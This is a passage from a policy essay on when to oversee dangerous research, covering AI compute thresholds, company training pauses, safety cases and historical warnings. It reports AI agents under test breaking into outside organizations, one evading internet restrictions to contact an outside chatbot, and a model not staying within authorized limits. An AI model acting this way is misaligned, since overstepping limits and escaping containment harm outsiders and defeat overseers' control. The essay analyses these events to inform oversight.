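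Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new technologies spread slowly from the laboratory into products and institutions, which leaves time to watch and respond. Lazar answers that AI is an exception in some areas. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a result on predicting clicks could reach Facebook's 700 million users within months of being presented at a conference. Today a company can replace the model behind its products with an update.

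### Compute, capability and release as triggers

Lawmakers and companies have tried three triggers for oversight of frontier AI. The simplest is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts this at about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and one with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶.

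The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so both of these models would count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and would cover only the larger one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's.

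| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the line; test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical incidents within 15 days |
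| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Measured capability | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Measured capability, with any pause depending on competitors | Publish risk reports and plans for improving safety |

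A developer can calculate compute before training begins and an official can check it, so neither has to predict what the model will be able to do. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Fifty successive improvements like the imaginary mathematician's 5% saving would cut the compute needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to about 7.7 × 10²⁴, below both the European and Californian thresholds, without making the model less capable. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but they would then cover many harmless models too.

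Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and adds safeguards when a model has them. Nobody can run the tests until at least a partly trained version of the model exists. The company also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, so this process alone is not oversight.

Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and two days later it began offering the model to selected customers. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking ability, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI made this decision alone, though it may have been the right one.

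Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that when one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. This is a real difficulty, and biologists avoided it in 1974 only because everyone observed their moratorium. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise when outsiders would most want it to hold.

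The third trigger is release, when most of the European duties begin and California's report on a new model is due. Release is a natural point to start protecting customers, but waiting until then relies on a model doing little harm beforehand.

### Harm before any release

Events in 2026 contradicted that assumption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, as were the Anthropic models that broke into three organizations. The people harmed were not customers and had not agreed to take part in the tests. A rule that applied only from release would have come too late to protect them.

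Existing laws regulate little of what happens inside the laboratory. California requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But its definition of a critical incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody physically might not count. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, or gives officials a simple way to halt a training run.

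In 2026, the companies themselves decided to pause training. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

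By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a second, broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Sources disagree about why. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

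These pauses show that stopping is practical. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume from the same point, so a pause delays the work and leaves computers idle but does not destroy what has been done. In Collingridge's terms, the decision to train is easy to correct as long as the model stays contained. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who paused before anyone had been harmed and asked the whole field to join them, OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their models had attacked outsiders. Each company decided for itself how long to wait, and competitors were free to carry on.

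On 12 September Dario Amodei, who was first author on the 2016 paper and now heads Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see a problem during training, whereas METR's investigators saw the July attack only afterwards. They would provide oversight only if they could delay the work as well as describe it.

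### A safety case for training

In September OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to make a safety case before continuing to train frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. Most earlier proposals for AI tied the safety case to a model's release.

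Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it would behave well even without the controls. Suppose a company wants to continue a training run that is half finished. It might argue as follows:

1. At its last test, the model could not break out of a well-secured computer network.
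2. The next stage of training will not raise its abilities beyond a stated level, and the company will test it again at fixed intervals.
3. If it does become able to break out, it has no connection to the outside world, and people are monitoring its actions.
4. If any test exceeds the stated level, training stops automatically.

The first claim weakens as training goes on, because training is meant to make the model more capable. The second is a forecast, and developers do not always know which abilities another month of training will bring. The argument therefore rests increasingly on the third claim. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated in July, so a reviewer now has good reason to demand evidence that the isolation works.

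The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders also applies to AI safety cases. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of an escape at one in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 10% chance of an escape if it does, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 0.5%, about fifty times the stated figure. As in the black-hole analysis, independent layers would help, so the developer could design the network, the monitoring and the automatic stop so that no single mistake disables all of them.

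The proposal's value also depends on who approves the safety case. If the company approves its own, writing it is still a useful discipline, but the review is no more independent than that of the RHIC laboratory, which chose its own reviewers. A regulator with the power to reject the safety case would provide oversight, but it would need staff who understand frontier training well enough to find the flaws, and most such people work for the developers.

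### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly, so governments often have to decide before much evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a danger may arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time between the stage when a technology's harms are hard to foresee and the stage when the technology is hard to control.

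The evidence is now stronger for some dangers than for others. Agents have attacked at least four outside organizations during tests, a possibility that someone could reasonably have dismissed as speculation before 2026. A government would be responding to a known hazard if it required secure test environments, prompt incident reports and outside inspection, but it would still be acting mostly on theory if it stopped frontier training indefinitely to prevent extinction.

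President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that companies can slow down individually when they have a reason to, but it does not show that they will when a rival is about to overtake them, the situation Anthropic's revised policy was written for.

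In an essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan question whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and urge governments not to skip the ordinary work of governing the technology. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by improving defenses against cyberattacks, because this helps regardless of which forecast is right. Better cyber defenses would have helped Hugging Face. But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI spreads slowly is about harm from widespread use, and the agents in July did damage without being in use anywhere.

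Safety measures can also make a model less useful. Thorstad calls this a safety tax, and argues that the technical methods proposed to guarantee shutdown impose a high one. Delay also does harm if AI would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters, as Good believed in 1965. These drawbacks are much stronger reasons against a long or general halt than against a two-week pause to repair a test environment, which costs little compared with training a frontier model.

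On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, a board committee on the subject and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor who finds a training run unsafe will have to persuade the company to stop.

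## How often foresight has been right

In seven of the eight cases, someone described the danger before anyone used the technology. The exception is CFCs, which people had been using for about four decades when the warning came.

| Case | Mechanism first stated | Shown to be feasible | Harm | Who warned | Who doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1934, with the wrong elements | 1939–40 | 1945 | Szilard | Rutherford, Fermi, Bohr |
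| Burning air and colliders | About 1943 for air, 1999 for the RHIC collider | Never; calculations ruled it out | None | Teller; a letter to a magazine | The physicists who did the calculations |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1985, by measured loss of ozone | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Molina, Rowland | DuPont and other makers |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Never, for ordinary laboratory strains | None known | Pollack, Berg, Singer | Watson, later specialists in infection |
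| Influenza experiments | 2001–04 | 2011, in laboratory mammals | None known from these experiments | Fink's committee, Lipsitch | Virologists who thought H5N1 could not spread easily among people |
| Mirror bacteria | 1992 in brief, 2024 in detail | Not yet | None | Two Purdue chemists, Esvelt, Relman | Ellington, Perrin |
| AI research papers | 2019, for GPT-2 | By 2024, with later models | Spam, fraud and propaganda, but no catastrophe | OpenAI | Researchers who suspected a publicity stunt |
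| Frontier AI | 1960 | 2025–26, in part | Break-ins in 2026, but no catastrophe | Wiener, Omohundro, Amodei | Thorstad, Kapoor, Narayanan |

### Insiders, doubters and dates

Most of the warnings came from people close to the work. Szilard hoped to produce the chain reaction he feared, Teller was working on the bomb, Berg put off his own experiment, and most of the researchers with a grant to work toward mirror cells came to oppose making them. Hardly anyone else knew enough to explain the mechanism. But familiarity with a technology did not always lead to a warning. The companies that made CFCs knew the gases better than anybody, yet two university chemists gave the warning.

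The people who doubted these warnings were as expert as those who gave them. Someone who trusted the most eminent physicists would have been wrong about atomic bombs in the 1930s and right about colliders in 1999, so eminence is little help in telling good warnings from bad.

People have misjudged the timing of new technologies in both directions. Most physicists in 1939 thought atomic weapons were a matter for the next generation, but the first one exploded six years later. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Two chemists asked for caution about mirror organisms in 1992, and in 2026 a mirror bacterium still seems at least ten years off.

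The cases differ most in whether anyone could confirm or rule out the danger before harm occurred. Counting neutrons settled the question for fission, and the record of cosmic rays nearly settled it for colliders. Specialists in infection settled most of it for recombinant DNA in 1977, partly with existing evidence. Nobody has found a comparable test for mirror bacteria, or for the claim that AI will escape human control.

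The warnings about fission and CFCs were right, while those about igniting the atmosphere, colliders and ordinary work with recombinant DNA were wrong. It is still unclear whether the fears about bird flu, mirror bacteria and frontier AI are justified. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, but its warning about GPT-2 came too early. These results don't show how reliable warnings are in general. All eight cases are well known, and a warning often becomes well known because of how it turned out.

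### The warnings nobody remembers

People remember Szilard because the atomic bomb worked. If a splitting uranium nucleus released only one neutron, a few historians might know his patent as a muddled proposal to use beryllium. Few people write the history of a disaster that did not happen, unless the precautions became famous, as they did at Asilomar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that both sides in the argument over long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Believers list a few old forecasts that now look prescient, and skeptics list a few that failed badly.

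Official inquiries can have the same fault. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on past hazards, and most of the cases in both involve a warning that nobody acted on. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, explains that the editors asked each case study's author when the first credible scientific warning had appeared. This helps explain why governments act late, but someone who starts from a disaster and searches backward will usually find a warning, and will miss that year's warnings of harm that never came. The editors knew about this gap and invited industry to send examples of precautions that had proved needless, but received none they considered suitable.

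### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined warnings that somebody had called false. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases. Most came from a few works, including books by opponents of the precautionary principle.

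Hansen and Tickner list all 88 of their verdicts in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national ones, then individual studies. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had restricted the activity and scientists had become highly confident, meaning at least 67% sure, that it did not pose the suspected risk.

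| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may help cause cancer but prevent botulism |
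| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the 28 real risks is the destruction of the ozone layer. A 1994 book treated it as a false scare, nine years after scientists discovered the ozone hole.

The four false positives include a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned, and American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a cancer warning from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism responsible does not operate in people.

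Swine flu was the false positive closest to a feared catastrophe. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, and two popular theories about flu cycles also pointed to one. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never returned. Officials suspended the program after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was appearing in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million other people.

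The swine flu warning was reasonable on the evidence available in 1976. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never formally discussed this. A few members reportedly talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Delay was a real risk, since in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Still, storing the vaccine would have provided a good deal of protection without exposing anybody to side effects.

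Hansen and colleagues conclude that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replies that they labeled many very uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, sometimes by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values or a statistical association as a proven cause. A nonexistent risk can count as real under such criteria, which would explain why they found so few false positives. Their list does put monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer, in the same category as dioxin. The standard for a false positive was also very hard to meet, because science can seldom show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases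 differently.

The four false alarms among the 88 cases do not amount to a 5% error rate, because 32 of the cases are unsettled. Another 11 were alarms that no government acted on. These do not meet the definition of a false alarm used for the list, but several were false in the ordinary sense, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If all 11 were false, the list would contain 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so about two-thirds of those 43 warnings would have been right. That is a high share, since the list includes only warnings that somebody thought were wrong.

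The 88 cases are less informative about research, because nearly all of them concern products or pollutants that people had already encountered. Scientists could look for sick animals or patients, which is evidence that someone warning about an experiment nobody has done doesn't have.

Scientists' training may also make them slow to give warnings. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that researchers in pure science should take more care to avoid wrongly claiming an effect than wrongly denying one, partly because nobody's welfare depends on the answer. Fermi followed this rule in 1939, although fission stopped being pure science in this sense within weeks of its discovery.

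### Forecasts checked against the calendar

A warning about research is partly a forecast of what will become possible and when. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins established what had happened for 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and 152 of those 435 (35%) had come true on time. A forecast counted as on time if it was off by no more than 30% of its length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

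Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often (36%) as forecasts of ten years (34%). The scoring rule favors long forecasts, because a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years in either direction and still count as a success, so this result is less encouraging for people who worry about distant dangers than it looks. Forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, much like those of the physicists and computer scientists in the eight cases.

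The accuracy of forecasts seemed to depend more on the method used than on how far ahead they looked. Forecasts extrapolated from numerical trends were right 48% of the time, while those made by asking experts were right only 16% of the time. That is discouraging, since most warnings about research are expert judgments. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so their low success rate may have been due to flaws in that study.

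Albright (2002) found a similar advantage for forecasters who could extrapolate a trend, in a set of technology forecasts from 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication proved correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Computing was already growing steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters could project that trend forward. People can do the same today for the computing power that goes into AI models. Szilard had no such trend to use in 1934, and biologists have little to extrapolate from when predicting when someone will build a mirror cell.

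The 1967 forecasts came from the book *The Year 2000*. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from it and found that only 12 had succeeded. The two studies probably judged different forecasts by different rules, so neither score reliably measures how good the book's forecasts were.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the charity Open Philanthropy and found its results hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. The RAND experts of 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were, since anyone can predict that the world's population will grow. Mullins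 concluded that the forecasts beat random guessing, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how the study modeled a random guess.

Many warnings of catastrophe have these faults too. Turing expected machines to take control "at some stage" but gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can ever show that his prediction was wrong.

According to *Futurism's Track Record*, people who wrote about future technology were fairly good at predicting what would become possible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting the social consequences. The author calls this an impression, not a survey, but it fits the eight cases well. If it is right, warnings of accidents deserve more trust than warnings of misuse, because accidents depend mostly on how the technology works, while misuse depends on what people decide to do with it.

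### Dangers fifteen years away

Some dangers are so distant that few scientists take them seriously. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by a research project that studies the future of AI, looks for past efforts against dangers of this kind. It uses six criteria:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Highly credible scientists are not very concerned.
- The prediction is complicated.
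- The remedy is of little use for anything else.
- People get one attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working.
- They begin at least fifteen years before they expect the event.

Some people had suggested that work on AI safety has all these features and that very few successful efforts share them. AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts usually fail or whether people seldom make them. Its four examples all concern atomic weapons: Szilard's patent, his campaign for secrecy, his letter with Einstein, and Wells's 1914 novel. The patent and the campaign fit the description best, though even the patent came only eleven years before the bomb, and it is unclear how much time Szilard thought he had.

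These four examples all concern one danger, so they are not enough to answer the question, but they suggest that fission is an unusual case to reason from. CFCs do not meet the last criterion, because they were already in use when Molina and Rowland warned about them. Mirror bacteria no longer meet the second, because many senior biologists are worried, and their concern probably improves the chance that somebody will act in time.

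### A prediction that keeps returning

Some warnings recur for reasons that have little to do with new evidence. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) examines why bioethicists keep predicting that terrorists will use the latest biotechnology for mass killing. They argue, with little variation, that some people want mass destruction and that technology X will make a dangerous pathogen easier and cheaper to produce and its makers harder to catch, so terrorists will probably use X. X has been recombinant DNA, gene editing and synthetic biology, and writers often cite the same few experiments, including the mousepox study.

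The essay accepts that such a prediction can be a legitimate reason for caution. But the prediction can also make its author's subject look more important than other people's, or frighten readers into accepting whatever remedy the author prefers, such as wide powers of surveillance.

The argument is weak where it moves from saying that attacks are becoming easier to saying that they are likely. According to the essay, the only verified biological attacks meant to cause mass casualties were those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sprayed anthrax in 1993. They failed so completely that nobody identified them until police investigated the cult for its 1995 nerve gas attack. Writers on the subject usually call an attack catastrophic only if it kills a tenth of humanity, and such an attack would have to be about twice as deadly as the 1918 flu. The essay predicts that a smaller attack would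 come first, and that governments would then make the next one much harder.

That last point is less convincing for a contagious organism, because the first one to spread well might also be the worst. Repeating a warning also doesn't make it false. Each technique may have made an attack a little easier, and decades without a successful one are weak evidence, because attacks would be rare anyway. The essay is most useful as a reminder to ask what the person giving a warning stands to gain. Berg gave up an experiment when he warned about recombinant DNA, whereas an author who warns of bioterrorism may gain a publication or a grant.

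### When one warning in five is right

Nobody has counted all the lines of research that might have led to catastrophe, along with the warnings about them, so the share of warnings that proved right is unknown. A hypothetical example can still show how that share depends on how rare dangerous research is.

Suppose that 2% of research lines would end in catastrophe if nobody intervened. Warnings catch 60% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 lines, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. People warn about 12 of the dangerous lines and 49 of the harmless ones, which makes 61 warnings, and the share that are right is

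(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 / 0.061 ≈ 0.20

So about one warning in five is right, even though the people who give them are fairly perceptive. Harmless lines of research are so common that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the dangerous lines correctly flagged. If warnings caught 90% of the dangerous lines, still only 27% of warnings would be right. If they caught 60%, as before, but wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless lines, 55% would be right. If only 0.2% of lines were dangerous, the original warnings would be right about 2% of the time.

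The warnings are very informative, even though only one in five is correct. Of the 939 lines that nobody flagged, eight are dangerous, or fewer than one in a hundred. A line with a warning is therefore more than twenty times as likely to be dangerous as one without.

Suppose a review costs $100,000 and reviewers judge nine in ten lines of research correctly. Of the 61 flagged lines, they would stop about 11 of the 12 dangerous ones and about five of the 49 harmless ones, so roughly two-thirds of the research they stop would be dangerous. Reviewing all 61 would cost about $6 million, or less than $600,000 for each catastrophe prevented.

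Banning all 61 lines at once would stop one more dangerous line, but also 44 more harmless ones, any of which might have produced a vaccine. For most harms, that loss would outweigh the benefit. A ban could still be justified if the harm were bad enough, because about one in forty of the lines that the reviewers cleared is dangerous, and few people would accept that chance of ending civilization. A ban also looks better when reviewers cannot safely test the danger and giving up the work would lose little, as with building a mirror bacterium.

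Reviewing or banning the flagged lines does not affect the eight dangerous lines that nobody warned about. Reviewing the other 939 lines in the same way would catch seven of those eight, but it would cost about $94 million and wrongly stop some 93 harmless projects. This assumes reviewers can recognize the danger when they look for it, which nobody could have done with CFCs in 1930.

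## At which stage oversight should begin

The imaginary reviewers, who judged nine projects in ten correctly, were equally accurate at every stage. Real reviewers face Collingridge's dilemma, so the case for starting oversight at a given stage depends on how much they could know by then and how much they could still change.

### The choice of question

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, imagines a physicist who thinks of a way to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb, an idea useful only for attack. If she drops it the next morning, nobody has to contain or censor anything, whereas any later intervention would take more effort and be less complete.

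Most ideas are harder to judge. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, points out that researchers seldom know what they will find, since otherwise they would not need to look, and that they may learn about something else entirely, as the mousepox researchers did.

Compulsory review this early would also threaten freedom of inquiry, because someone would have the power to forbid a thought. Koepsell accepts that such regulation is "tricky at best, Orwellian at worst". This objection applies to censorship, but not to a scientist's own scruples or a colleague's advice. Douglas separates two claims that scientists often confuse. One is that the state should leave them free to choose their work, and the other is that they may choose it without considering how people will use the results. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.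 Some scientists defend it by saying that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas replies that if this value outweighed everything else, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as they help science.

### The grant proposal

Reviewers can examine the specific methods and materials named in a grant proposal, and the applicant can still change the plan by rewriting it. Freedom of inquiry is a weaker objection to oversight at this stage, because nobody has a right to public money for a particular experiment. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that oversight of laboratory work with the potential to cause a pandemic has already shifted from judging the work afterwards to weighing its risks and benefits early on.

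One objection is that this review will prevent discoveries nobody can foresee. Marie Curie pointed out that when radium was discovered, no one knew it would be useful in hospitals. A committee weighing risks against benefits at the time would have had no medical benefit to count. Funders can answer much of this objection by asking about benefits only after they have found a plausible route to serious harm, so that scientists never have to justify most basic research.

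Another objection is that review turns into paperwork. According to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, some researchers argued that American dual-use policy missed research of concern, discouraged valuable work and took too much time. If all these complaints are right, reviewers were spending their effort on the wrong projects. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends adding standard screening questions to existing forms, with quick review for low-risk projects and a fuller assessment for dangerous ones. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, and screening each takes one hour while a full review takes 100. Fully reviewing every proposal would take 100,000 hours, while screening them all and fully reviewing the most worrying 5% would take 6,000. The screening is worthless if applicants answer as carelessly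 as many AI researchers wrote their impact statements in 2020, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers that indicate low risk.

### The first demonstration

Reviewers are less likely to stop harmless work if they wait for an experimental result, because until then they can only predict the danger. Physicists had such a result once they had counted the neutrons from fission. But sometimes the first successful experiment could cause the disaster, as creating a mirror bacterium might.

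By this stage other laboratories may be close behind, and researchers often argue that if they stop, somebody else will do the work anyway. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because over a long enough time it would justify any research at all. He proposes a rough test with scores out of 100. Let R be the risk, L the likelihood that others will discover and use the thing independently, and P the protection or other benefit that research now might bring. A scientist may go ahead only if

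L + P > R

His extreme example is ice-nine, a fictional substance from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. It scores 100 for risk, 99 for likelihood and 0 for benefit, so research on it fails by one point. Research on smallpox scores 90, 70 and 10, and fails by ten points.

The test rightly makes scientists consider whether their work would protect anyone, but it should not add the likelihood that others will succeed (L) to the protection gained (P). If others are almost certain to make ice-nine and no defense is possible, making it first helps nobody. Yet Koepsell's rule would permit the research for a trivial benefit of two points. A better test would multiply L by P and compare the result with the risk that the research adds. The score in favor of making ice-nine would then be zero.

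Douglas doubts that stopping research is as futile as researchers claim. Any of the flu researchers who paused in 2012 could have broken the agreement, but it held for a year. A delay of months or years may be long enough to prepare defenses or rules, and even short delays may add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. He also argues that a scientist may have reason not to join a group that does wrong, even if her own contribution makes no difference, much as people have reason to cut their own carbon emissions. This argument concerns blame and would not make anyone safer. The pause is better evidence that stopping can help, but it worked in a small field, and stopping achieves less when many competitors can do the same work.

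### Publication

By the time of publication, the research findings are known. An editor can remove a method and leave the conclusion, so science loses less than if the experiment had never been done. Koepsell is firmest about this stage. He thinks it is often acceptable for scientists to theorize about a deadly subject even when they should not spread what they learn.

But suppressing a result that already exists can draw attention to the hazard. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret program. A list of forbidden experiments, or a paper with its methods removed, could also show an attacker where to look.

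A good reason to review research earlier and more quietly is that a biologist who changes her plan before the experiment leaves no gap in the literature for anyone to notice. Reviewers can also publish how many projects they changed and on what general grounds, without describing the dangerous step. Withholding those details makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the reviewers judged well, so some outsiders need confidential access.

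### Release and wide use

Some harms appear only when people use a technology. For example, a drug may cause cancer in patients who also take certain other drugs. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) argues that early assessment and public engagement are valuable but not enough to direct innovation. Investments, routines and users' habits also shape a technology, and these develop later, so regulators still need to oversee it after release, even if the earlier reviews were good.

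Starting at this stage is risky because people by then have a stake in the technology. The European Union promoted first-generation biofuels as a green technology. *Experiments, Ethics, and New Technologies* reports that when doubts about the fuels grew, member states with an economic interest in them fiercely resisted changing the policy. Better information may also come too late to be useful. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Regulators may have to act before losses appear, because intervention may no longer work by the time they fully understand the problem.

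### A model of the trade-off

A simple model multiplies the chance that reviewers can recognize a danger at a given stage by the chance that they can still control it. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Recognizable | Controllable | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Funding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| First demonstration | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Wide use | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

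Out of 100 dangerous lines of research, reviewers who acted only at the first demonstration would stop 30, more than at any other stage. But if the first success cannot be undone, the chance of control at that stage might fall to 0.1. Reviewers would then stop only six there, compared with 24 at funding, which would become the best stage. With these figures, funding is the better choice whenever the chance of control at the demonstration is below 0.4. Reviewers should therefore ask early whether anyone could reverse the first success, as they could with a contained training run but not with a mirror bacterium.

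The model leaves out the size of the harm, the expense of review and the benefits lost when reviewers stop harmless work. Those lost benefits are probably the strongest argument against early review, when reviewers know least. The model also assumes that somebody looks for a recognizable danger and that people with power believe the warning, which Szilard could not count on in 1939. It treats the two chances as independent, although a subtle danger may be both slow to recognize and hard to control, as ozone loss was.

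### One gate or several

Reviewers can also check at more than one stage, although the model has them choose only one. Suppose that they check at all four, and that a danger they can recognize at one stage remains recognizable later. They stop nine of the ten dangers visible at the question stage, 16 of the 20 that become visible at funding, 15 of the 30 that first appear at the demonstration, and three of the 30 that first appear in wide use. The total is 43, compared with 30 for the best single stage. Checks at funding and demonstration alone would stop 39, so the earliest and latest checks add only four and should be light unless something alarming turns up.

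Under graduated review, researchers answer a few questions at the start of every project, and certain results trigger closer scrutiny, such as an organism surviving outside its container or a model passing a test of hacking ability. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) makes a related case for matching the method of ethical assessment to a technology's maturity.

The advantage of a single gate is that researchers know when they have passed it. Graduated review can fail because each new step looks small, or because researchers move the trigger when they reach it. To prevent this, someone else has to set the triggers in advance and have the power to enforce them. An irreversible step should still have a hard gate just before it.

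*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes graduated rules for new data that could train biological AI models. The vast majority of data would fall in level 0 and have no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. For the most sensitive data, researchers could send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that had been checked.

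They would apply these controls before the data become generally available. An experiment with a genetic model called Evo 2 helps to explain why. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on human viruses. When some of the paper's authors trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model therefore offers limited protection if anyone can obtain the data and train the model on them.

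Restrictions would be lifted for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly then saves lives. But the ranking of the data is still a hypothesis. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for dangerous models, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works widely, the rules for the lower levels are too lax.

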